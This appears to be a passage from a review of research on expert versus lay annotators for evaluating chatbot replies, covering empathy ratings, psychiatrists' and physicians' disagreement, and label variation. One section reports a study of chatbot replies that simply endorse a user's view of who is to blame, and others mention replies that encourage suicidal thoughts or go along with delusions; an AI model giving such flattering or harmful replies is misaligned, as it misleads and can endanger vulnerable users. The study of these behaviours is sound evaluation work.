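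Early evidence on hate speech also favored experts. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared labels from crowdworkers with labels from feminist and anti-racism activists. The crowdworkers called more tweets hateful, and models trained on the activists' labels performed better. But there is no independent record of which tweets were hateful, so those models may have performed better only because the activists' labels were more consistent and therefore easier to predict.

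Later work found that models trained on Waseem's tweets and on four other collections tended to flag tweets in African-American English as abusive more often than other tweets. If activists and crowdworkers both misread the dialect, comparing their labels would not reveal the error.

### Empathy, criterion by criterion

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Fifty came from each of four datasets. Each dataset had its own rating questions, 21 across the four, and three experts answered all of them. Two were senior communications professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three also co-authored the study.

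The table gives weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones. The first column of figures shows the median for the three pairs of experts. The other columns compare the experts' median rating with the crowd's average rating and with the ratings from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Criterion | Expert and expert | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
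| *Empathetic Dialogues* | | | |
| Empathy | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| *EPITOME* | | | |
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| *Perceived Empathy* | | | |
| Understood | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Validated | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Affirmed | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
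| Accepted | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Cared for | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Seen | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Motivation | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| *Lend an Ear* | | | |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Advice giving | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
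| Self-oriented | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The crowd disagreed with the experts more than the experts disagreed with one another on 17 of the 21 criteria. The true gap may be a little larger, because the median of three experts is less variable than any one of them and so is easier to agree with. The same applies to Gemini's figures.

Crowdworkers were also more generous, giving higher average ratings than the experts on 18 criteria. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the other three saw it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw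 validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way, but a stray answer was more likely among the crowdworkers because each conversation had up to 11 of them and only three experts.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers collected the ratings. The same three experts rated everything, while the crowd's ratings came from many people and, for three of the datasets, from earlier projects. Each conversation had between one and 11 crowd ratings, and Snow and colleagues needed seven or more workers to match an expert on some emotions. The experts' shared background also matters, because a professor and a former trainee may agree either because they are both right or because one taught the other the same habit.

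### When a supportive reply agrees too much

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious quality of supportive replies. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

The researchers defined nine behaviors in three groups. "Soothe" covers comforting the user, "Reframe" offering another way to see the situation, and "Endorse" agreeing with the user's view of who is to blame or what other people intended. For example, "They clearly don't respect you" is Endorse when the user has only guessed at someone's motives. Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 of the replies, and 94 lay people rated those and 30 more, with about three ratings per reply.

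| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and expert average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and expert average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| One lay rater and another (ICC) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Behaviors found by both experts that the lay majority also found | 86% | 67% | 60% |
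| Behaviors ruled out by both experts that the lay majority also ruled out | 59% | 80% | 86% |

Chi and colleagues emphasize that lay people missed 40% of the Endorse cases, and conclude that ratings by ordinary users have a blind spot for replies that reinforce a user's view of events. The evidence is weaker than the 40% figure suggests. Lay people caught 18 of 30 cases, or 60%, with a plausible range of 42% to 75%, which includes the 67% for Reframe. The experts also disagreed a good deal about Endorse. Their agreement with each other was 0.40, no better than the lay average's agreement with them, though averaging helped the lay raters. The comparison also counted only cases that both experts had marked, so neither expert could miss any.

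The finding on helpfulness is firmer. Replies in the friend's voice endorsed more and reframed less than replies in the therapist's voice, but lay people rated them about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A developer who asked only which reply was more helpful would have missed this difference. It is unclear whether the difference matters, because the study did not follow anyone to see whether endorsement did harm, and agreeing with a person who has really been mistreated may be the right thing to do.

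### Which tasks produce a gap

The empathy study suggests that crowds fall further behind experts on less subjective questions. On the 13 criteria where experts agreed with one another at 0.55 or more, the crowd fell short of the experts' level of agreement by 0.36 on average. On the other eight, it fell short by only 0.09. This difference is partly arithmetic, since low agreement among the experts leaves the crowd less room to fall short. A small gap on a subjective task may therefore be a sign of divided experts rather than a skilled crowd.

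Visible evidence in the text did not reliably bring the crowd's scores closer to the experts' either. Advice is easy to spot, and the experts agreed well with one another on how much practical advice a reply contained (0.77), but the crowd's agreement with them was 0.34. Crowdworkers may have seen the same advice and scored it more generously. If so, adjusting for each person's strictness, as Snow and colleagues did, would narrow the gap.

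A better predictor may be whether both groups understand the question's words the same way. Crowdworkers came closest to the experts on whether a reply showed warmth and whether it was on topic, which are everyday ideas. They differed widely from the experts on "dismissing emotions", which the experts understood through a theory of good listening. "President" and "anger" are also everyday ideas, and for those, two workers or a simple vote were often enough.

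Experts also seem to have an advantage when good items differ only slightly. Professionals and crowds ranked the German translations, which varied widely in quality, in the same order, but they disagreed on the Chinese ones, which were closer in quality. This matters for chatbots because developers increasingly compare replies that are fluent and sensible.

Finally, the effect of expertise depends on whether the question is about the text or about the world. The medical students' knowledge misled them when they had to report only what a sentence said, but it would have been essential if they had been asked whether the sentence was true. These patterns come from a handful of studies that differ in many other ways, so they are reasonable guesses to test on a new project rather than established rules.

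### Whether lay people are the better judges

Experts are the wrong standard for some questions. Several of the Perceived Empathy criteria concern how far a reply would make its recipient feel understood, validated or cared for. Recipients know the answer, and the researchers collected their ratings for this dataset. On six of the nine criteria, the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts' ratings were (0.11), even though the experts agreed fairly well with one another.

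Kumar and colleagues reply that both crowdworkers and recipients may have given high ratings out of politeness. Weighted kappa is lower when one group gives higher ratings than the other, so the experts' stricter ratings would have lowered their agreement with the recipients even if they were just as good at telling which replies helped. A correlation would help settle this because it isn't affected by how generous each group is overall. Until someone reports one, the result is a serious warning about expert ratings of other people's feelings, but it does not show that crowds read those feelings well, partly because a kappa of 0.33 is low.

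Another counterargument is that feeling supported is only part of what makes a chatbot's reply good. Someone who is angry with a friend may feel well understood by a chatbot that agrees the friend is selfish, and may then lose the friend over a misunderstanding. Although this person knows best whether they feel supported, they may be a poor judge of the advice. This concern motivated Chi and colleagues' study, although they have not yet shown that the harm occurs.

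The argument for lay judges only supports asking the people a reply affects, but in both studies crowdworkers rated messages meant for somebody else. Lay people also differ from one another. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) investigates how workers' own biases may shape their labels for sexist hate speech, and cites evidence that beliefs about race affect how toxic people find African-American English. Speakers of that dialect have knowledge that other annotators lack, whether or not they have a professional qualification.

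A form that asks only which postpartum reply is better makes new mothers judge the drugs and pharmacists judge the tone.

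## How far experts agree with one another

Expert reference labels usually combine the views of two or three people. If most qualified experts would give nearly the same labels, it matters little which ones a project hires. Otherwise, the labels depend on who was available, and a model that matches them has learned the views of those particular people.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how far experts agree in mental health. They wrote messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them, and collected 360 replies from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The messages covered ten risks, such as a model encouraging suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion.

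Three certified psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using a written description of each score. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. They did not know which model had written which reply.

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
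| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| All eight together | 0.269 | 0.525 |

Researchers often call an ICC (the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items) poor if it is below 0.40, and the ICCs for a single psychiatrist's scores are all well below that. One cause was that some psychiatrists were stricter than others. Psychiatrist A gave an average score of 4.19, B gave 3.76 and C gave 3.64. The gap was widest on boundaries, which measured how clearly a reply explained the limits of a chatbot. A averaged 3.82 on boundaries and C averaged 2.13, with C giving 332 of the 360 replies a 2.

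In later interviews, C explained that a reply earned a high score for boundaries only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A first looked for anything that could hurt someone, B considered whether the reply would lead the person to seek help, and C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies, and that an average of the three scores may match nobody's judgement.

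The interviews are good evidence that the disagreement over boundaries was not random, but it looks easier to settle than the researchers suggest. A and C could probably agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI. They would still disagree about whether it should, but the chatbot's developer could set a policy on that and write it into the rubric. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion among the experts would help, because it might produce conformity instead of independent judgement.

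The paper's account of expert C is also inconsistent. C's scores averaged 4.73 for severity of harm and 4.78 for likelihood of harm, the highest of the three experts, which the paper presents as evidence that C saw the most danger. But it also describes 1 as the worst score and 5 as the best on every scale. If that is correct, C saw the least danger and was the most lenient judge of harm, despite being the strictest judge of boundaries. If higher scores instead meant more danger, C would have considered nearly every reply about as harmful as possible, which is hard to believe.

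Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which is worse than chance. The researchers say this shows that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but a simpler explanation is that some psychiatrists gave higher scores overall than others. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they differ on every reply, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would differ only half the time. Alpha is then 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, even though neither rater has ranked any reply above another. C's near-constant 2 would have a similar effect.

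### How large the disagreements were

The researchers also measured how far, on average, the three scores for a reply were from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 give a distance of 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. The average distance was largest, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. It was 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, and 0.461 for those that risked punishing behavior related to ADHD. Jafari and colleagues stress that experts disagreed most where the stakes were highest, and the first three of these risks are all high-stakes.

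Disagreement was 0.14 points greater on suicide than on ADHD, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.26. These two categories come from near opposite ends of a list of ten, so the true difference is probably smaller. Disagreement seems to be greater on dangerous topics, but only by a fraction of a point.

When replies are similar in quality, differences of about a point between raters can produce a very low ICC. The average scores suggest that most replies were reasonably good. If the set had also included many terrible replies, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on those, and the ICC would have been higher even if they had disagreed just as much about the rest. The study is therefore stronger evidence that psychiatrists disagree about how to rank decent replies than that they disagree about which replies are dangerous.

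### Two physicians per case

HealthBench, the source of the postpartum example, allows a similar analysis with many more experts. OpenAI developed it with the help of 262 physicians and released it in 2025. It uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to grade whether a chatbot's reply meets each criterion in a rubric. To check this grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 widely used criteria.

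Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. Each case paired one reply with one criterion, which physicians marked as met or not met. At least two physicians judged each of the 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them.

Disagreement between physicians limits how well any grader can score against them. When two physicians disagree, a grader can match only one of them. With two physicians on every case and 77.5% agreement, a perfect grader would match at most about 89% of their labels (77.5% plus half of the remaining 22.5%).

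The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so by chance alone they would disagree on only 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of cases. They actually disagreed on 22.5%, so their agreement beyond chance is roughly 1 − 22.5/35.4 = 0.36, not far above the psychiatrists' overall ICC of 0.27.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the labels by source. Only 2.4% came from differences in how often each physician marked criteria as met, and 15.8% came from differences in how often replies met each criterion. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

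### What the leftover contains

The leftover variation in labels includes differences between cases on which physicians agreed, although Borgohain and Mariathas treat it mainly as disagreement over particular cases. For example, a criterion might require a reply to recommend emergency care. If one reply clearly does so and another never mentions it, two physicians who label both replies correctly will give them different labels, even though the criterion and the physicians are the same. The researchers' statistical model had no separate term for the individual case, so this variation is counted as part of the leftover.

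The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of the two parts. The variance between two physicians' labels is 0.5 when they split on a case and 0 when they agree. They split on 22.5% of cases, so the average variance is about 0.11, or 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves about 60%.

| Source of variation in the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Physicians' general strictness | 2.4% |
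| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Leftover: differences between replies on which physicians agreed | about 22% |
| Leftover: disagreement about particular cases | about 60% |

The last part could have several causes. A physician might have a lasting view that affects only certain replies, such as wanting a warning whenever a chatbot names a drug. They might also judge a borderline reply differently on another day, misread it or click the wrong button. Borgohain and Mariathas call the first kind "pattern noise" and the second "occasion noise", terms from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein.

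These causes of disagreement can't be told apart from the data, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. If one physician says a reply about antidepressants meets a safety criterion and the other says it doesn't, there is no majority. A third physician's grade might show which view is more common, but not whether the outvoted physician made a mistake or had a good reason. No physician graded the same case twice either, so nobody knows how many of these judgements would have changed on a second grading.

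### When a patient's details are missing

Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas used these tags to compare rates of disagreement.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

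Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of disagreement (the ratio of disputed to undisputed cases) by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01, plausible range 0.82 to 1.25).

The postpartum question shows how missing information could cause disagreement. The user does not say whether she is breastfeeding or takes other medicines, so two physicians may judge the reply with different patients in mind. Psychiatrist B similarly told Jafari and colleagues that rating a reply meant imagining who would receive it, and that a colleague might imagine someone else.

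The tagged cases behind the finding about medical uncertainty probably all come from HealthBench's "hedging" conversations, which test how a chatbot expresses uncertainty. Across the three groups, physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases, exactly the rate for the hedging conversations. Two physicians can agree that a reply admits uncertainty while disagreeing about the best treatment, so the finding does not show that physicians agree on unsettled medical questions.

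It also does not prove that adding context would reduce disagreement. Nobody added the missing details to the same conversations and had physicians grade them again. The criteria for incomplete conversations may be harder to apply, and the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on from information such as the wording of the criterion and the length of the reply. Their best model of this kind scored 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a project could not use it to decide reliably which cases need a third physician. They also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, although they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded.

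### Why the two studies seem to clash

The psychiatrists' personal standards appear to matter a great deal, while differences between HealthBench physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation. Much of this contrast arises because the 2.4% measures only how strict each physician is overall. It would miss a physician who was strict about referrals and lenient about tone, because the two habits would cancel out. The psychiatrists' overall averages likewise differed by at most 0.55 points, far less than the 1.69-point difference on boundaries. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed physicians to differ in how they applied each criterion, about half of the 15.8% of variation first attributed to the criterion was attributed to these differences instead. Such habits may therefore explain around 8% of the variation, about three times as much as overall strictness.

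The number of raters also matters, because one unusual psychiatrist can dominate a study of three but would hardly affect one of 186. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, meaning it shows that such disagreement can happen, not how common it is. HealthBench gives a better picture of typical physicians but has no interviews that could reveal their reasons.

The rating scale may also affect how much experts appear to agree. A yes-or-no form can hide small differences in strictness, since a lenient physician's 4 and a strict one's 3 might both become "met". But if the cutoff falls between the two ratings, the form turns a small difference into a complete disagreement.

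Finally, agreement depends on the question experts are asked. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five models' answers to clinical questions were correct. Their average kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, depending on the model. The psychiatrists also rated correctness, but their ICC was only 0.20. For them, correctness meant how well a supportive reply conformed with clinical evidence, which leaves more room for interpretation.

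### Editors who saw the same faults

Agreement among professional editors also depends on the question they are asked. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied "slop", a popular term for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. They took their news articles from the collection that Russell and colleagues had used to test whether people could recognize AI writing.

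Three professional copy-editors did a practice round and discussed the guidelines together, then read 45 articles and ten short answers to search questions. They first decided whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages and labelled the faults, such as irrelevance or repetition. For the decision about whether a text was slop, the kappas for the three pairs of editors were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, so they agreed about as often as chance would predict.

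The editors labelled about 36% of articles as slop, and agreement was low (0.07 to 0.21) even on a measure designed to handle uneven labels. Both findings weaken Shaib and colleagues' explanation that the kappas were low partly because slop is uncommon.

The editors agreed more about where the problems were. Depending on the pair of editors, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages the other marked. These figures are not corrected for chance, and editors who mark a lot of text will often overlap by accident. Still, texts with more marked passages were more likely to be labeled slop (a correlation of 0.63). The editors may have noticed similar faults but differed on how many it takes to make a text slop. If so, marked passages would be more useful to a developer than a verdict on the whole text.

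In Russell and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users were nearly always right about whether a person or an AI had written articles from the same collection. The people who judged quality were a different group, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that experts can share a skill and still disagree about quality.

### What a larger panel can fix

One response to low agreement is to hire more experts and average their scores. If one rater's ICC is r, the expected ICC for the average of k raters is

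k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Across all eight qualities, the ICC is 0.27 for a single psychiatrist's ratings and rises to about 0.53 when the ratings of three psychiatrists are averaged, and 0.77 with nine. For boundaries, a project would need 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75.

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, used a larger panel. Fifteen counselling experts rated 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. They gave an overall score and four others based on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. Each session received eight to ten ratings, and the researchers did not train the experts to apply the scales consistently.

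For four of the five scores, the ICC was only 0.20 to 0.26 for one expert, but the published figures for the panel average were 0.79 to 0.84. Those higher figures are consistent with all 15 experts rating each session. With nine ratings per session, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76, so the average would still be far more reliable than one expert's rating.

The panel could also detect the effect of an AI counsellor's instructions. Some counsellors had only a minimal instruction, while others had to follow a structured conversation and reflect on the client's words twice before each question. With the structured instructions, the same model scored 0.8 to 1.1 points higher on the four scales. Comparing two systems over several sessions requires less agreement than scoring one session precisely, because individual experts' errors tend to average out across sessions.

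Averaging the experts' ratings did not make the fifth score reliable. This score measured how well the counsellor responded when the client argued against change. The ICC was 0.03 for a single expert, and the published figure for the panel was only 0.30. The experts described the simulated clients as compliant, with little resistance, so the counsellor often had nothing to respond to. More realistic clients might have fixed this problem, but adding experts would not have.

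Averaging also raised the figures in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), where the mean scores of five experts had ICCs from 0.75 to 0.94. Working backward through the formula gives an ICC for one expert of about 0.37 on the weakest scale (instructions for taking a medicine) and 0.76 on the strongest (Western diagnosis). A developer who hired one expert would therefore get much less consistent labels than the published figures suggest.

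A large panel cannot settle a disagreement about standards, such as whether every reply must state that it comes from an AI. It would only measure the midpoint between the two views more precisely.

### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that projects should stop treating disagreement as a defect. In one of their examples, annotators had to say how a sentence relates antibiotics to typhus. The sentence says that, with antibiotics in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT to control the insects that spread typhus. Some readers infer that antibiotics treat the disease, since otherwise the shortage would not matter, while others see no clearly stated relation. A split vote shows that the sentence is a poor example for teaching a model how people express treatment. Developers lose that information if a project writes a more detailed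 rule to force everyone to agree.

They also call it a myth that experts are better annotators. In their work on medical sentences, experts agreed with one another on only 30% of sentences, and their average accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the crowd. The experts still did better on seven of the 12 relations, but they scored 0.31 on the vague relation "associated with", where the crowd scored 0.87. Without that relation, the averages would be 0.84 for the experts and 0.80 for the crowd.

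*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) extends the argument to training and testing models. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one view can be right. A model that gives a 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another may accurately reflect human opinion, but a test with a single correct label cannot measure that accuracy. She therefore urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels. In a review of research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "consensus trap" for practices that treat disagreement as technical noise.

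Some disagreement is simply error. If a physician misreads a dose, keeping the resulting label could teach a model something dangerous. Plank accepts that annotators make mistakes and calls separating mistakes from real variation an important challenge. Aroyo and Welty also discard some labels. They mark workers as low quality if they often disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with anyone else. This rule could remove an expert whose knowledge no one else in the group shares, such as the only pharmacist.

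The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) takes a sensible middle position by not deciding in advance whether variation is information or noise. Once a project has paid for each annotator's labels, keeping them all costs almost nothing and lets researchers decide when they have more evidence.

### Asking the same person again

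Asking annotators to review their labels can help separate mistakes from real disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled sentence pairs as implication, contradiction or neutral, and explained their choices. In a second round, they read everyone's explanations and marked each one as valid or not. A label counted as an error if the annotator who chose it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it. This catches slips without treating minority views as errors. But a confident annotator may defend a mistake, and an unsure one may abandon a good answer after seeing that the others disagree.

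*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) analyzes the same annotations. Agreement between pairs was fairly low, with kappas from 0.31 to 0.41, and the annotators had different habits. For example, one chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction". *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly found that some pairs of annotators in a case study consistently agreed with each other while others consistently disagreed. Such patterns are unlikely to come from random slips, but they could come from a lasting misunderstanding of the guidelines, so they don't prove that every view is reasonable.

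A more direct test is to have people label the same items again, as one of Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists did. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) suggests how to interpret the results alongside agreement between annotators.

| | Annotators disagree with one another | Annotators agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Each person repeats the same label | Different but stable views | A clear item |
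| People change their labels | An ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work | Unusual, perhaps a shared error or a change in public attitudes |

In one study, 16 crowdworkers labeled 200 items across four language tasks, then labeled them again two weeks later. They repeated their own labels 74% of the time, only slightly more often than they matched one another (67%). Much of the apparent disagreement between them may therefore have come from individuals labeling inconsistently. However, the researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

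The experiment did not confirm that the table works. Two language researchers judged whether each item was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their judgements did not predict where items fell in the table. They also struggled to agree with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks.

Experts can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, they repeated their first diagnosis in only 53% of cases. If physicians grading chatbots are similarly inconsistent, much of the disagreement in HealthBench could disappear or reverse on a second reading.

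Other expert judgements are steadier. Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026), in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, had two professionals rate spoken descriptions of films for blind viewers, one in German and one in Italian. Each rated some items twice, and their overall ratings were fairly consistent, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.72. Consistency was much lower for some specific faults, with a kappa of only 0.04 for whether a description left a gap in the context. The items included both professional descriptions and much worse AI ones, which makes it easier to give consistent overall ratings. Each language had only one rater, so the study could not measure agreement between professionals.

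Nobody ran this test on the three psychiatrists. C would probably give most replies a 2 for boundaries again, because C could state the rule behind the score. It is harder to guess whether A, whose boundaries scores were spread across 3, 4 and 5, would give each reply the same score again.

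## What annotator expertise does to trained models

Better labels do not always make a better model. Suppose a fifth of the labels on a group of similar sentences are wrong at random. The correct label is still the most common one, so a model that learns the most common label will be right more often than the annotators. Expertise should therefore help a model most when it removes systematic errors, which do not average out. Researchers can test this by training the same model on labels from different people and scoring each version on the same items.

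Besides the same items and an independent test set, a fair comparison of experts with non-experts needs the same guidelines, time, pay and number of labels per item. None of the experiments below has all of these, so it matters what else changed along with the annotators. (Snow and colleagues' headline classifier predicted too poorly to settle much, and the REALM experiments varied how reliable annotators were, not what they knew.)

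### Four sets of labels for the same restaurant reviews

In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had four kinds of annotator label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simpler task, annotators chose which of five topics, such as food or service, a sentence gave an opinion on, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named what the opinion was about. For "The soup was cold", an annotator would choose food and negative, then mark "soup".

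Three crowdworkers labelled each sentence, as did three students from computing-related courses. Google's Gemma 3 labelled each sentence five times. A majority vote decided each of these three sets of labels. The expert labels came from one doctoral student with experience of this kind of annotation. The researchers then trained several models on each set of labels, or showed them examples from it, and tested them on 924 other sentences. The table gives F1 scores.

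| | Crowd | Students | Gemma | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simple task* | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, shown 50 examples | 86.0 | 86.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| BERT classifier | 77.0 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| Hier-GCN | 79.7 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| *Harder task* | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, shown 50 examples | 58.6 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
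| T5 with the MvP method | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| T5 with the Paraphrase method | 52.8 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 61.7 |

On the simple task, the choice of annotator made little difference to model performance. On the harder task, every model scored between 4.8 and 12.7 points higher when trained on the expert's labels than on the crowd's. Gemma did best when trained on its own labels, probably because it was learning to reproduce its own output.

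The expert had several advantages besides expertise. The crowdworkers and students started from unlabeled sentences, while the expert reviewed labels from an earlier project and had helped check them during that project. Of the 1,435 labels for the harder task, the expert accepted 1,333 unchanged. The "expert" labels are therefore the work of several people and were corrected at least twice.

Two annotators with similar experience made the test set. As they worked, they refined the guidelines, mostly on which words to include in a marked phrase, and the expert then revised the training labels to match. A model trained on the revised labels therefore learns the conventions used in the test set. Crowdworkers often marked too many words, and a model that copies this habit loses points even when its interpretation of the sentence is correct. The simple task has no phrases to mark, which may be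 why the gap almost disappears there.

The voting rule also hurt the crowd's results. A label was kept only if two of the three people agreed on the topic, the opinion and the exact phrase, so if all three marked slightly different words, the label was dropped. Agreement on this task was only 32% among crowdworkers, compared with 51% among students, and both groups had noticeably fewer labels than the expert. Voting on the topic first and then the phrase might have saved many of the lost labels.

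The comparison between crowdworkers and students is in some ways more informative, because both groups labelled from scratch, with three annotators per sentence, and most people in both had little or no annotation experience. The fine-tuned Llama model scored 3.9 points higher with the students' labels than with the crowd's, which is nearly two thirds of the gap between the crowd and the expert. Across all the models, this was also the difference that reached statistical significance. Expertise cannot explain it. Differences in care or motivation are a more likely cause, because the students worked for course credit over several weeks, while the crowdworkers earned £9 an hour and finished in two days.

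Agreement was a poor guide to how useful the labels were. On the simple task, two students misread the guidelines and marked topics that a sentence never mentioned as "neutral". This lowered the students' agreement to 63%, compared with 79% for the crowdworkers, but models trained on the two sets did about equally well, probably because the other students outvoted them. The researchers then added a warning for the crowdworkers, so the two groups had slightly different instructions. On the harder task, Gemma's five runs agreed with one another 90% of the time, but its labels were less useful than the students' for training Llama.

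None of this required knowledge of restaurants. The doctoral student had experience with the task but no domain expertise, so the study provides little evidence about whether a pharmacist's labels would improve a medical chatbot.

### Photographs of the eye

Medical imaging has produced a clearer case of errors that only specialists caught. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Krause and colleagues at Google (2018) studied photographs of the retina, which diabetes can damage. Retinal specialists graded each photograph separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, a majority vote of general ophthalmologists caught 83.8% of eyes with at least moderate disease. Discrepancies arose most often because the ophthalmologists had missed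 tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another vote among similar doctors would probably miss many of the same bulges.

The researchers used a small set of the specialists' consensus grades to tune their model, while most of the training labels still came from ordinary grading. The probability that the model scored a diseased eye above a healthy one rose from 0.934 to 0.986. But they also gave the model sharper photographs, which would make tiny bulges easier to detect, so we can't credit the improvement to the specialists alone. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the specialists' knowledge from the effect of discussing each case.

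Annotators' medical training made little difference to the models in Dumitrache and colleagues' study, probably because a careful reader could find the answer in the sentence being annotated.

### Who checks the preference comparisons

Many public collections of preference comparisons are unreliable. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) addressed this by collecting 40 million comparisons and keeping the 26 million that passed a mixture of human and automatic checks. In a smaller experiment, they started with a reward model trained on already filtered data, added new comparisons and varied who checked them. They scored each reward model by its average accuracy on tests of whether it prefers the better reply.

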